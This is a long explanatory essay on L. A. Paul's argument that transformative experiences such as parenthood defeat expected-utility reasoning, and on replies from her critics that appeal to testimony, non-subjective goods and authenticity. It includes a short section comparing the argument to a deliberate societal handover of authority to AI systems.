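# Deciding on outcome-based and moral reasons without knowing what the result will be like

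## Why does not knowing what an outcome will be like threaten rational choice?

People deciding whether to have a child usually try to picture what being a parent would be like and whether they would be happier. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argued in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that nobody can rationally choose either way on this basis, because nobody knows what having a child of their own is like until they have one. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) extended the argument to other large decisions. Some philosophers hold that a person can estimate how good an unfamiliar experience will be without knowing how it feels. Others think that benefits and harms apart from how the experience feels, such as those to health or relationships, can settle the choice. Another reply is that duties and rights may require or forbid an act whatever its results are like. The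 dispute also bears on choices whole societies might face, including whether to hand final authority to AI systems.

### Expected utility and the missing numbers

Paul's target is decision theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. A person lists what might result from each option and gives every possible outcome a value (its utility, *v*) and a probability (*p*). She then multiplies value by probability for each outcome and adds up the products:

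EU = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The sum is the option's expected utility, and the rational choice is the option with the highest sum. The probabilities are the person's credences, or degrees of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a childless woman has a credence of 0.7 that parenthood would go well for her and 0.3 that it would go badly. She values the good outcome at 100, the bad one at −50, and staying childless, which she knows well, at 40. (The figures are invented.) Having a child has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) = 55, which is more than 40, so she should have the child. But if the good outcome is worth only 70 to her, the expected value is 34 and she should stay childless. Her choice therefore depends on how good the good outcome would be for her, and the answer changes at about 79.

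Paul accepts that ordinary people reason roughly, and she counts a choice as rational if it uses approximate values that have some basis. But she argues that the woman has no basis at all for the 100 or the −50 before having a child, so calculating correctly from those values would not make her choice rational. Paul borrows a comparison from the decision theorist Paul Weirich. Someone who takes the train because they irrationally believe the plane will crash acts irrationally, even though the choice follows from the belief.

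Decision rules for cases where nobody knows how likely the outcomes are don't help either, because they still require values for the outcomes, which this woman lacks. Maximin selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which for her would mean staying childless (40 against −50). Maximax selects the option with the best possible outcome, which would mean having the child (100 against 40).

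On Paul's account, the labels "goes well" and "goes badly" do not tell her enough. Paul makes a similar point about Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread that some people love and others find disgusting. Newcomers can split the outcome into "tastes delicious" and "tastes disgusting", but they still cannot assign values because they do not know how intense either experience would be. In the parenting sum, intensity is the difference between 100 and 70, which was enough to reverse the decision.

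### Mary and the vampire

Paul argues that the values are out of reach by drawing on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything that science can teach about colour. When she walks out and sees something red, she still learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the case to argue about whether the mind is wholly physical. Paul takes no side on that and relies only on the claim that some knowledge comes, in practice, through experience alone.

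Paul then supposes that Mary has only the science that real people have. Mary does not know how red will look to her, so she does not know whether seeing it will bring joy or terror. Even if she somehow knew that it would bring joy, she would not know what joy at seeing red is like. Paul concludes that Mary cannot know the value of seeing red before she sees it.

An experience is *epistemically transformative* for someone if she can know what it is like only by having it. Tasting durian for the first time is a trivial example. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes her core preferences or values. Paul uses "transformative experience" only for experiences that do both, and her main example opens her 2014 book. In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), you have a single chance to become a vampire, painlessly and permanently. Your friends have all done it and love it, and they tell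 you that no mere human can understand what it is like. It is hard to rely on their enthusiasm when making your choice, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, adds the worry that the bite itself may have distorted what they want.

The two kinds of transformation cause different problems. Tasting durian doesn't change your values, and you can move on if you dislike it. A change of values raises a puzzle even for someone with excellent information about the future. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul imagines a happily child-free person who learns from all the available research that, if she became a parent, she would consider parenthood far better than her present life. If she wants to maximize her later self's satisfaction, she should give up her present self. Standard decision theory works from present preferences and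 doesn't settle how much later ones should count.

Paul says that prospective parents cannot know what parenthood will be like, because the attachment between parent and child depends heavily on the particular child, who does not yet exist, and looking after nieces and nephews is not close enough. Others doubt this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that caring for a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replied that someone with experience that close may know, in which case becoming a parent would not be epistemically transformative for them. So whether a choice raises her problem depends on who is choosing. Her argument looks strongest when nothing in a person's past resembles the new experience, as when someone deaf from birth considers an implant that would let him hear.

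### What kind of value is missing

In Paul's terms, an outcome's *subjective value* is the value of what it is like to live through that outcome. All its other value, including the value of health, relationships, knowledge and justice, is *non-subjective*. When someone becomes a parent, the delight and exhaustion she lives through contribute to the outcome's subjective value, while the existence of a child who has a good life contributes to its non-subjective value.

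In *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, Bykvist (2015) explains that subjective value includes the lived character of beliefs, emotions and desires as well as pleasure and pain. But Bykvist finds the idea unstable, because Paul sometimes writes as if the intensity of an experience contributes directly to its value, and sometimes as if its value depends on how much the person cares about it. On the second reading, Mary would not need to know what red looks like in order to value seeing it. She would need to know only how much she will like it, which may be easier to find out.

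Paul considers this gap worse than ordinary uncertainty. Someone who bets $100 on a coin does not know how it will land, but she knows what winning would be worth to her. Sebo and Paul (2021) argue in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that the value of the outcome in a transformative choice is undefined, because the chooser cannot represent an essential part of it well enough to assess it. Since that value is one of the *v*s in the formula, the sum is undefined too.

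### The argument in five steps

The clearest statement of the argument comes from three of Paul's critics. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. Some life decisions, including whether to become a parent, carry a chance of an outcome that contains an epistemically transformative experience.
2. If an experience would be epistemically transformative for someone, she does not know beforehand what it would be like.
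3. If she does not know what the experience would be like, she cannot rationally judge the subjective value of an outcome that consists in having it.
4. If she cannot rationally judge that value, she cannot rationally choose between options when one of them would lead to that outcome.
5. So there are life decisions, including whether to become a parent, that she cannot make rationally.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and step 2 is true by definition. Step 1 looks harmless, but Dougherty and colleagues point out that it covers a great many decisions. If Mary accepts her first invitation to a date, she has some small chance of one day becoming a parent as a result. A blank value multiplied by a tiny probability is still blank, so by this argument she could not rationally decide about the date either. Almost any decision has some chance of leading to a new experience, so the argument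 would rule out rational choice nearly everywhere. That is a good reason to suspect one of the later steps. Paul has since narrowed her claim to high-stakes choices, where people's reports conflict and the chooser's core preferences may change.

Critics disagree about which step of the argument fails. Dougherty and colleagues reject step 3, the move from not knowing what an outcome will feel like to not being able to judge its subjective value, because evidence such as other people's testimony can support an estimate. They find step 4 "highly plausible". Ruth Chang and others dispute step 4, the move from not being able to judge the subjective value to not being able to choose. They think a person who doesn't know what the outcome will feel like can still have enough grounds to choose, because its other value can settle the choice. The two objections are independent, since someone could think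 that what parenthood feels like is impossible to estimate and the choice is still rational, or that the feeling is decisive but can be estimated.

### What the argument takes for granted

In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) finds that the argument depends on three assumptions: that values are real mental states people consult when they deliberate, that subjective value is central to the choice, and that a person has to find this value by imagining the outcome.

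Many economists would not grant the assumption about mental states. They use utilities to summarise a person's preferences, and they consider her choice to have a child rational as long as those preferences are consistent. Not everyone thinks that rationality depends on how a person deliberates, either. Villiger gives the example of someone who resolves to try for a child if it rains on her next birthday. If having a child does maximise her expected utility, her choice is rational on a theory that assesses only the choice itself. These replies protect decision theory from Paul's argument, but they are little help to a woman who does not know what value to give to having a child, because she still has to form a preference and would like to have a reason for it.

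Paul's case for putting subjective value at the centre is partly cultural. In affluent Western societies, she says, people treat parenthood as a personal matter in which their own future experience counts heavily, so leaving that experience out means abandoning the usual way of thinking about the choice. This supports the conclusion that if you choose by what the result will be like for you, you cannot choose rationally. It does not show that you ought to choose that way, and in the 2015 paper Paul allows that some readers may conclude that moral considerations should play a larger role. Her second argument, which does not depend on custom, is that the unknown feel of the experience might be good or bad enough to outweigh everything that is known. These two arguments provide most of the support for step 4.

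Step 3 depends on the assumption about imagination. Paul holds that a person finds an outcome's subjective value by imagining it, and that she can do this only with kinds of experience she has already had. Imagining the outcome matters partly for accuracy, but also for authenticity, since Paul considers a choice authentic when it is made from the chooser's own point of view. Villiger notes that on Paul's account, even someone who miraculously knew the right value without having imagined the outcome would not be choosing authentically. According to Villiger, critics have probably attacked this assumption about imagination the most.

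Paul also excludes choices that an overriding outside reason settles. Bykvist lists several that Paul concedes could be rational, such as refusing to become a vampire because it is deeply immoral, or refusing to join a war because it is unjust. The reason need not be moral. A large enough cash reward could make it rational to try Vegemite, however it tastes. Paul also sets aside obviously bad outcomes, such as being eaten alive by sharks, which people can rationally avoid without having experienced them or imagined them in detail. Her problem concerns the remaining choices, where no outside reason is decisive and the experience could turn out good or bad.

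Paul's own solution is for a person facing a transformative choice to ask instead whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become, whether or not it turns out to be good. Villiger reports that few have accepted this solution, partly because Paul gives no reason why the unknown feel of the new life, if it could outweigh every other value, could not also outweigh the value of discovery.

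### Handing control to AI

An AI handover is a deliberate, hard-to-reverse transfer of final decision-making authority over a society to AI systems. It differs from AI systems seizing power and from people slowly losing influence without anyone choosing it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to reset those goals. On that definition, people might still get much of what they wanted after a handover, but they would no longer have the final say over their society's goals.

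Handing final authority to AI systems has much in common with Paul's cases. Nobody has lived in a society where AI systems hold that authority, so nobody knows from experience what it is like. Living in one might also change what people value, since a generation that had never held final authority might not miss it. And if people came to regret the handover, they would lack the authority to undo it. Sebo and Paul extend the idea of transformative choice to groups, up to whole societies, arguing that a group can have beliefs and values and that a decision can change these in ways its members did not foresee. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) applies both kinds of transformation to decisions that people make with the help of AI predictions, and warns that such predictions can make radical uncertainty look like ordinary uncertainty. In those cases, however,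 AI informs a choice about something else, such as a course of study or a job, whereas in a handover people would give away the authority to choose. The comparison with parenthood is also imperfect, because a society has no single point of view from which to imagine the result. Its members would live different lives under it, and many of them would have had little say in the choice.

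## Can you know how good an experience will be without knowing what it is like?

Dougherty and colleagues agree with Paul that a childless woman cannot know what parenthood is like, but they deny that this stops her from estimating how good or bad parenthood would be for her. Their claim is only about subjective value, and they don't appeal to duties, rights, or benefits apart from the experience itself.

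### Character and value

The character of an experience is how it feels, and its value is how good or bad it is for the person who has it. People can value the same feeling differently. Mary might prefer the taste of sugar to that of salt, while the guard outside her room prefers salt. Even if sugar tasted the same to both of them, tasting it would be worth more to Mary.

A person can therefore have evidence about how good or bad an experience would be without knowing what it would be like. Someone who has never given birth does not know what a long labour is like, and few people know what a year without human contact in a maximum-security prison is like. People who have had neither experience can still judge that both would be bad in themselves. Mary has never been in love, but the novels she has read give her good reason to think she would value it.

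Chang (2015) argues in *Transformative Choices* that Paul weakens her own case by making an exception for obviously terrible outcomes, such as shark attacks. A shark attack is as new to most people as parenthood is to the childless. If people can judge how bad a shark attack would be but not how good parenthood would be, the newness of parenthood can't be what stops them. A more obvious difference is that nobody enjoys shark attacks, whereas people's responses to parenthood vary widely.

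### Three sources of evidence

Dougherty and colleagues describe three ways to learn about the value of an experience without having it: other people's reports, other people's behaviour, and one's own experience of similar things.

Their main example of learning from reports is the Mystery Closet. A funfair offers customers an experience so rare that almost none of them will have had it before. Entry is free, and thousands of people have gone in. Every one said afterwards that they greatly valued the experience. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, and it would be rational for her to go in. Nothing is at stake except the experience, so no duty or outside benefit explains why going in would be rational.

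Some real reports are nearly as uniform. People who have never been tortured know from those who have that torture is terrible, and they can rationally turn down an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo it.

More often, reports conflict. Suppose Mary reads that half the people who eat durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like the taste, and the other half find it slightly nauseating. She should then have a credence of 0.5 that she will like it. She can rationally eat it if she enjoys risk, but should leave it alone if she dislikes risk. Eating it is a gamble, but she knows the odds and roughly what she could gain or lose.

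Behaviour is also evidence of how good an experience is. When a dog called Sparky races along a beach and chases a seagull with his tail wagging, anyone watching can see that he is having a good time, even though no human knows what it is like to be him. A lifelong teetotaller can also tell that a laughing, affectionate drunk is enjoying herself, and someone who has never had severe depression can tell that a friend who has stopped eating, sleeping and seeing people is having a bad experience. Behaviour is probably a poorer guide to how good parenthood is, since parents can hide how they feel.

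Vegemite illustrates how someone can judge a new experience from similar ones, although Paul had used it to make the opposite point. Mary reads that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, so she knows it must taste a little like soy sauce, parmesan or anchovies. If such foods have always revolted her, she probably won't like Vegemite. She needs her own tastes as well as the description to predict this, so her evidence is more personal than a survey of other people's enjoyment.

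Dougherty and colleagues accept that spending time around other people's children can't give someone complete knowledge of parenthood, but they think partial knowledge is enough to estimate how good being a parent would be. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children, and doesn't much mind the unpleasant parts, has some reason to think he would value being a parent.

### Why the decision still seems impossible

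According to Dougherty and colleagues, Paul's argument seems convincing partly because it mixes two kinds of ignorance. They use *qualia-ignorance* for not knowing what a particular experience is like (qualia are the felt qualities of experience), and *which-ignorance* for not knowing which of several experiences one will have. Someone walking home under a grey sky has which-ignorance, because she does not know whether she will stay dry, though she knows what wet and dry walks are like. Humans have qualia-ignorance about how it feels for a bat to find an insect by echolocation. Even if it feels only one way, so that there is no doubt about which experience it is, humans do not know what that experience is like.

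Mary's uncertainty about whether seeing red will bring her joy or terror is which-ignorance. Not knowing what joy at seeing red is like is qualia-ignorance, which Dougherty and colleagues do not find troubling, because Mary could still be sure that the joy would be good. They make the same point about Paul's vampire example, in which you might turn out to loathe chicken blood and crave human blood, so you do not know which experiences you would have. Decision theory is meant to deal with this kind of uncertainty.

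They do think that life-changing decisions can be very hard, for reasons that also apply to familiar experiences. One reason is that the evidence can be sparse or messy. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. You then have some evidence about whether the next object will be toothpaste, but it doesn't support any particular degree of confidence.

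Real evidence about durian is similarly mixed. Mary reads in a guidebook that many people consider it a delicacy and a minority find it disgusting, her pen pal calls it the king of fruits, and her guards say it is no big deal either way. Some philosophers think that someone in her position should have a range of credences instead of a single one. To use invented numbers, suppose that Mary's credence that she will like durian runs from 0.5 to 0.9, and that liking it would be worth 10 to her and being disgusted by it −20. The expected value of eating it then runs from −5 to 7, so the calculation doesn't settle whether she should eat it.

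A person may also have no common scale for the things she is comparing. A woman might be confident that she would be happy with or without a child, but the happiness of pursuing her own projects is very different from the happiness of watching a child grow up. Suppose she is torn between the two lives, and then learns that the childless one would include an extra week's holiday a year. If both lives had been worth exactly the same to her, she would now prefer the childless one. If she is still torn, no single number for each life captures her preferences.

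The choice may also change what she prefers, but familiar experiences can do that too. Dougherty and colleagues conclude that big decisions may be hard or even impossible to make rationally, but not because a person must have the experience to know what it is like. This is a good objection to Paul's explanation of the problem, though it is less help to a prospective parent whose evidence is as messy as Mary's.

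### Putting numbers on a new sense

Chang shows how someone could estimate the value of a very unfamiliar experience. Mike May had an operation in 1999 that partly restored his sight after 43 years of blindness. Chang supposes that before the operation May did not know what seeing would be like, but could give probabilities to the different ways it might affect him. In her example, seeing has a 50% chance of being thrilling, a 35% chance of being confusing and depressing, and a 10% chance of being frightening. The values below, including the 0 for the remaining 5%, are invented.

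| What seeing might be like | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thrilling | 0.50 | +60 | +30 |
| Confusing and depressing | 0.35 | −20 | −7 |
| Frightening | 0.10 | −40 | −4 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | | +19 |

If staying blind counts as 0, the operation has the higher value. Chang also thinks that sight could benefit May apart from how it feels, for instance by bringing him closer to his family, but this sum doesn't include such benefits.

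Paul would ask where the 60 comes from, since the label "thrilling", like "delicious" for Vegemite, doesn't specify how intense the experience would be. Chang answers that May has felt thrilled, depressed and frightened before, so he can give each a rough value even if sight would thrill him in a new way. A rough value is enough with these figures, because the total stays positive as long as the thrill is worth more than 22 to him. But if the chance of a thrill were only 20% and the chance of confusion and depression were 65%, the total would be −5, and May should refuse the operation. The result therefore depends on how good May's evidence is about people like him. May did find his new sight hard work. He had trouble picking out Coke cans in a shop and holding a conversation while looking at the other person.

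In *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, Pettigrew (2017) sets out the general method. Someone considering adoption does not know how much she would value being a parent, so she treats each possible value as a different way the world might be. Parenthood is worth 10 to her in one possible world, 3 in another and −12 in a third. She knows the value in each case by definition, but she still needs a credence for each case, which she can base on how other parents value parenthood. If 10% of them value it at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12, and her application is certain to succeed, adopting has an expected value of 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8. On these invented figures, adopting would be slightly worse than a childless life worth 0, even though seven parents in ten are glad to have children.

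### How well people predict their own feelings

If Paul is right that imagination fails for transformative experiences, people should be worse at predicting their feelings about transformative events than about ordinary ones. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, looked for this difference in studies of affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings. These studies typically ask some people how happy they expect to be after an event, such as a football game or a serious diagnosis, and ask other people how happy they are once it has happened. The error is the difference between the two averages. People usually overestimate how much events will affect them.

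Mathony and Messerli started with the 84 studies whose results an existing meta-analysis had combined. They counted an event as transformative if it was both new in kind and likely to change a person's preferences. They excluded many studies, often because the researchers had asked about particular emotions instead of happiness. This left four studies of transformative events, with 926 participants, and 44 studies of ordinary events, with 4,104. They averaged the errors, giving larger studies more weight.

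The average error was 0.7057 for transformative events and 0.6969 for ordinary ones, measured in Hedges's g, which is the gap between two averages relative to how much individuals vary. The difference between the two errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.486). Failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test. It indicated that any difference was smaller than 0.24, the lowest threshold they had found for an effect that matters to patients.

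This is some evidence against Paul, but it comes from only four studies. The equivalence test had 2,367 degrees of freedom, so it seems to have treated each participant as a data point and taken little account of how much transformative events differ from one another. Happiness ratings may also miss part of what Paul means by subjective value. Mathony and Messerli say they cannot rule out that participants made their predictions by thinking about how other people react, in which case the studies did not test imagination.

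The errors were also sizeable for both kinds of event, so the result does not show that people are good at imagining transformative experiences. On a conference poster about the study, Mathony and Messerli suggest that the same biases may distort both kinds of prediction, and that people may misremember experiences they have already had. If so, imagination would be a worse guide to familiar outcomes than Paul assumes, and there would be more reason to rely on reports from people now living with an outcome, as Dougherty and colleagues recommend.

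### Is it still your own choice?

Paul accepts some of this. Dougherty and colleagues say she agrees that Mary can rationally rely on other people's reports in the Mystery Closet and simple durian cases. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), she went further, writing that people should listen to research on what is likely to make them happiest, and that expert advice "solves the value gap problem" by supplying information about values that they cannot get for themselves. If so, a person with good enough evidence can fill in the missing value without knowing how the experience feels.

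Paul's main remaining objection is that a choice made this way is not authentic. In her 2014 book she warned of "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality" in place of personal deliberation. She gives two examples. Sally has always thought a child would make her happy, but she decides not to have one simply because she knows she will be better off without one. Anne has always thought a child would make her miserable, but she has one simply because she knows it will be best for her. Paul finds both decisions bizarre.

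Dougherty and colleagues don't find Anne's decision bizarre. She used to believe that she would hate being a parent, and she changed her mind when she learned how other parents felt. They think Paul's objection confuses two ways in which a decision can be "first-personal". The person deciding can imagine her future from the inside, or she can aim to satisfy her own preferences. Anne did only the second, which seems to be all that matters for authenticity.

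Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, supports this with a survey example. Suppose that 70% of a large random sample from your population value parenthood highly. Without other evidence, you might reasonably be 70% confident that you would too. But if you then learned that everyone in the sample had very different values from yours in every other part of life, you would abandon that figure. Someone who was simply obeying the majority would have no reason to abandon it, but you would, because you were using the survey to find out about yourself.

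This seems to answer the charge that relying on evidence means giving the decision away. In her 2019 reply, Paul also raises a different worry, about understanding. She imagines telling a man who has been blind from birth that green would be his favourite colour if he could see. He would learn something about value, but not what seeing green is like. Gaining sight might also make him worse at finding his way around and change his relationships. Knowing what the new life was like would help him understand why it was worth these drawbacks. Lacking that understanding is a real loss, but it does not make his choice irrational. Villiger argues that people can meet even Paul's own standard of authenticity by combining others' reports with reflection on their own past and present desires.

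Paul also thinks that a transformative choice is about what kind of person to become, and that someone may reasonably turn down a life in which she would be happier. The issue here is whether the preferences she would acquire should guide her now, which a better estimate of her future happiness would not settle.

### When other people may not be like you

Paul also replies that people respond very differently to the same outcome. Everyone who enters the Mystery Closet is pleased, but some parents are overjoyed and others regret having children. In her book she pointed out that it is hard to learn from a friend's happiness as a parent unless you know which similarities between you matter. She also pointed out that no well-documented research showed which personalities become happier after having a child. Dougherty and colleagues agree that reports are less useful when they vary, but see this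 as another case of messy evidence.

The philosopher Sarah Moss makes the worry more precise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her version with an example about childbirth. Suppose that 50% of people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural (an injection that numbs the lower body) do. A woman who plans to decline one cannot take 50% as her own chance, because the figure for her group is 10%. Moss argues that a woman who cannot rule out declining one does not *know* that her chance is 50% either. Moss also holds that people should act on what they know, including what they know about probabilities.

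A person who knows about the group can include it in her calculation. Suppose that a fifth of women decline the epidural, and that the rate of miraculous experiences among them is 10%. The rate among the other four-fifths must then be 60% for the overall rate to be 50%. A woman who thinks she is equally likely to accept or decline should put her chance of a miraculous experience at 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

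Relying on surveys is harder when nobody knows which traits matter. A prospective parent may have a trait that makes parenthood much worse for people like her, and no survey may have measured it. But a patient who relies on a drug's average success rate may also have an undiscovered trait that stops the drug working for her. If this risk made it irrational to act on statistics, it would rule out much of ordinary medicine too. Pettigrew rejects Moss's argument, partly because accepting it would mean giving up many of the features that make Paul's challenge distinctive. Moss's point still gives people a good reason to ask who answered a survey and to be less confident when they cannot find out.

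### Capacities no human has ever used

Chang allows one exception, which is a basic capacity that no human has ever used, such as teleporting oneself by thought alone. She calls a capacity basic if it is not built out of other capacities, as with seeing and hearing. Someone deaf from birth does not know what Beethoven's Fifth Symphony sounds like, but she can find out the range of ways in which people respond to it, and she can ask people who resemble her. Chang thinks this is enough for a rough estimate of how good hearing it would be. If no human had ever used the capacity, there would be no responses to look up and nobody to ask.

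She thinks that becoming a vampire is plausibly another such case, since it would give people capacities that no human has had. But in Paul's story your vampire friends can tell you about it, and their reports are some evidence even if the bite may have distorted them. The exception fits the first vampire better, because that person would have had no reports, nobody to watch and no closely similar experience. If they had generally enjoyed new things, this would have been some evidence, though hardly enough to assign a value to life as a vampire.

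## Can other benefits and harms settle the choice?

Suppose Mike May could not judge, before his operation, how good or bad seeing would feel. Chang argues that he could still have chosen rationally, because the feel of sight is only part of what the operation would bring him, and probably not the largest part. This is her objection to step 4 of Paul's argument.

### Weighing what May already knows

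May could know in advance that sight might bring him closer to his wife and children, make him less dependent on others for everyday tasks and give him more varied contact with strangers. Chang says such goods have "objective value", her term for non-subjective value. May already has some idea of what closeness and independence are worth to him, so he can value them without knowing what seeing is like.

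Chang thinks these goods weigh against the feel of seeing in the ordinary way, as a higher salary weighs against a longer commute. They do not override it, as a right might override a gain in welfare. But she thinks they make up so much of the total that May can give sight a rough overall value. What seeing turns out to be like would then raise or lower that value within some range.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the goods and harms May knows about put sight 30 points ahead of staying blind. If his new life could feel at most 20 points better or worse than his present one, sight would come out between 10 and 50 points ahead, and he should have the operation even though he does not know the exact figure. But if the feel could make a difference of 50 points either way, the range would run from −20 to 80, and the known goods and harms would no longer settle the choice. So the argument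 works only if there is a limit to how much the feel can matter, and Paul replies that the feel may matter more than everything else.

The comparison that Chang uses is also much easier than the one May faces. She says he can know that gaining sight would be better overall than having a hot poker in his eye. That is true, but he has to choose between sight and blindness, whose rough values may overlap. Chang answers that decision theorists have ways of handling rough values, and that someone can treat two such options as roughly equal or "on a par". It might then be rational to choose either, but the known goods would not have told May which to choose. (Chang's own view, that commitment can create reasons, is a separate proposal.)

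Chang accepts that a few choices depend mainly on what the outcome will feel like. Someone deciding whether to have a sumptuous meal cares mostly about how it will taste, so if she can't judge the taste, she can't value the meal. Having a child is different, according to Chang, because the choice is mainly about whether to bring a person into the world and into your life. She cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined "experience machine", which would give people a perfect illusion of any life they liked. Someone who cared only about experience would have no reason to refuse it, yet many people would rather have real friends and real achievements. This is good evidence that other things matter besides experience, but it doesn't show that experience matters little, since a person who refused the machine might also refuse a life of real achievement in which she was always miserable.

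### The evil demon

If parenthood turned out to feel terrible, that would seem to matter a great deal. Chang suggests that it would matter mostly because of the harm that goes with a bad experience, not because of the feel itself. She tries to separate the two with a story about an evil demon.

Suppose having a child would make your life go much better, but the demon interferes with your brain so that parenthood feels like drudgery. If your days really were full of drudgery, that would be bad for you apart from how it felt. Chang therefore assumes that the feeling is false, like a dream or hallucination, and that your life is going well. She thinks the feeling then matters much less and doesn't have to stop you from giving parenthood a rough value.

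Next, the demon makes parenthood feel like torture. The agony seems to matter even if nothing in your life corresponds to it. Chang explains this by saying that agony makes a person's life go worse, as traumatic nightmares every night would, so it counts as an objective harm. To remove that harm too, she imagines that God immediately erases the experience from your life. Some felt badness may remain, but she finds it strange to think that this could stop you from judging that having the child would be good for you.

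The torture case does not help her much. She reclassifies the agony as an objective harm rather than a subjective one, but it is harmful because of how it feels. A prospective parent who does not know how parenthood will feel does not know how large this harm will be either. The objective value that the parent could supposedly judge in advance now has an unknown part, so Paul's problem remains.

Erasing the agony doesn't solve this. If God makes it so that the agony never happened, there is no felt badness left to weigh. If it did happen, then part of your life went very badly, whether or not you remember it. A patient who could take a drug to wipe out the memory of surgery would still have a strong reason to ask for an anaesthetic. Chang also assumes that the child makes your life much better overall, which is what a prospective parent wants to find out.

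The drudgery case is more successful. People who fear a bad experience partly fear a fact about their lives, such as having no time for anything but chores, and they can often find out how likely that is. Chang puts little weight on the demon. She thinks the larger mistake is to treat a choice between lives as a choice between experiences.

### Choosing by the story of a life

In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen (2015) goes further than Chang and argues that people should usually make big life choices on a "story-regarding" rather than an "experience-regarding" basis. They should ask which option would better help them achieve something valuable, in a way that builds on their past and fits their commitments. One couple might have a child as the next stage of their relationship, while someone else might stay childless to work for a cause. Neither choice requires knowing what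 parenthood is like.

His example is the painter Gauguin, who left his family and moved to Tahiti. Gauguin presumably did not know what living there would be like, but he could know that becoming a great artist would be better for him than remaining a mediocre one. What he did not know was whether moving would make him a great artist. That is ordinary uncertainty about probabilities. (Kauppinen is asking only what was good for Gauguin, not whether he wronged his family.)

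Kauppinen criticises Paul's own solution, which is to choose by whether you want to discover what the new life is like. He supposes that finding out what parenthood is like is worth 10 points to him, and that never finding out what staying childless is like is worth −5. The experience of being a parent could be worth anything from −100 to 100. He says it would be irrational to choose for the sake of the discovery and ignore so much else. Paul could make a similar complaint about choosing by the story of a life, since that also leaves out how the life will feel.

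One of Kauppinen's two answers is that goods such as achievement, friendship and integrity typically matter more than happiness in life choices. People often give up some happiness for them, though he admits that not everyone does, and that there may be no common scale for comparing achievement with pleasure. These choices are weak evidence for his view. Someone who takes a stressful job because it is worthwhile accepts some unhappiness, but that doesn't show she would accept an unlimited amount.

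Kauppinen's other answer is that most life choices make little lasting difference to happiness. He thinks an experience is good in itself only to the extent that it contributes to happiness, so a person doesn't need to know exactly what it will be like. People overestimate both how strongly events will affect them and how long the effects will last. Kauppinen concludes that a person's average happiness will probably be about the same whichever way she chooses. He makes an exception for outcomes that are predictably bad, such as living with an abusive partner or caring for a severely disabled child without support.

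This answer depends on evidence about how good or bad new experiences turn out, so it is a version of Dougherty and colleagues' reply and could not persuade anyone who thinks such evidence is useless. Average results can also hide a minority who stay unhappy for years. Even people who recover have lived through the bad years, which a prospective parent could reasonably want to avoid.

Villiger says Kauppinen holds that subjective value is "generally irrelevant" to the choices Paul discusses. Kauppinen's own conclusion is more cautious. He says that choosing by the story of a life is *typically* rational, and he accepts that Paul's sceptical argument can't be answered in rare cases where a choice could have dramatic, lasting and unpredictable effects on experience. Paul would probably say she had those cases in mind.

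### Texture fetishists

Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, argue that people can often choose rationally on the basis of other values, at least if they are not "texture fetishists", who care so much about exactly how an experience feels that they let this decide the matter. Suppose a woman knew that she would love her child, enjoy most of her days and keep her friends and her job. If she still hesitated only because she did not know exactly how that love would feel, the label would fit her, but her hesitation would be odd.

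Bykvist (2019), in *Paul’s Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, compares eating durian with larger choices. If the fruit is safe and nothing else is at stake, it makes sense to care only about the taste. But a war may be unjust, and having a child may affect a parent's career and add to carbon emissions for generations. Bykvist thinks that someone who said he had joined a war to find out how fighting felt would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed. He doubts that many life-changing choices remain once we exclude those where other values are important.

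His example works well against Paul's proposal that people should choose for the sake of discovery. It works less well against the ordinary wish to know whether a new life will be a happy one. A woman who decides against having a child because she fears years of misery has a serious reason, and she is worried about being miserable at all rather than about exactly how the misery would feel.

In her 2019 reply, Paul rejects the label. She says she never meant to put other values aside, but only to argue that they don't settle many personal choices. A woman with a thriving career may see large benefits both in keeping it and in having a child. She wants to know what each life would be like because she can't have both.

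Paul also argues that people sometimes can't judge the other values until they know how the new life feels. A parent may choose to play with her baby instead of finishing an important work project. She now values both differently because of her attachment to the baby, and she couldn't have known beforehand what that attachment would be like. If Paul is right, May could have listed "closeness to my family" as a benefit of sight without knowing how much that new closeness would be worth to him.

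This is plausible for love and intimacy, whose value lies partly in how people feel about each other. It is much less plausible for money, physical safety or the ability to read a letter without help, which May could already value when he was blind. Chang's argument is therefore most convincing when the main benefits are of a kind the person already understands and they clearly favour one option.

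### How much weight do people give to the feel?

Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, tested Paul's claim that people in affluent Western societies treat what the experience will be like as central to choices such as parenthood. They first worked out how much weight subjective value would need for Paul's argument to succeed.

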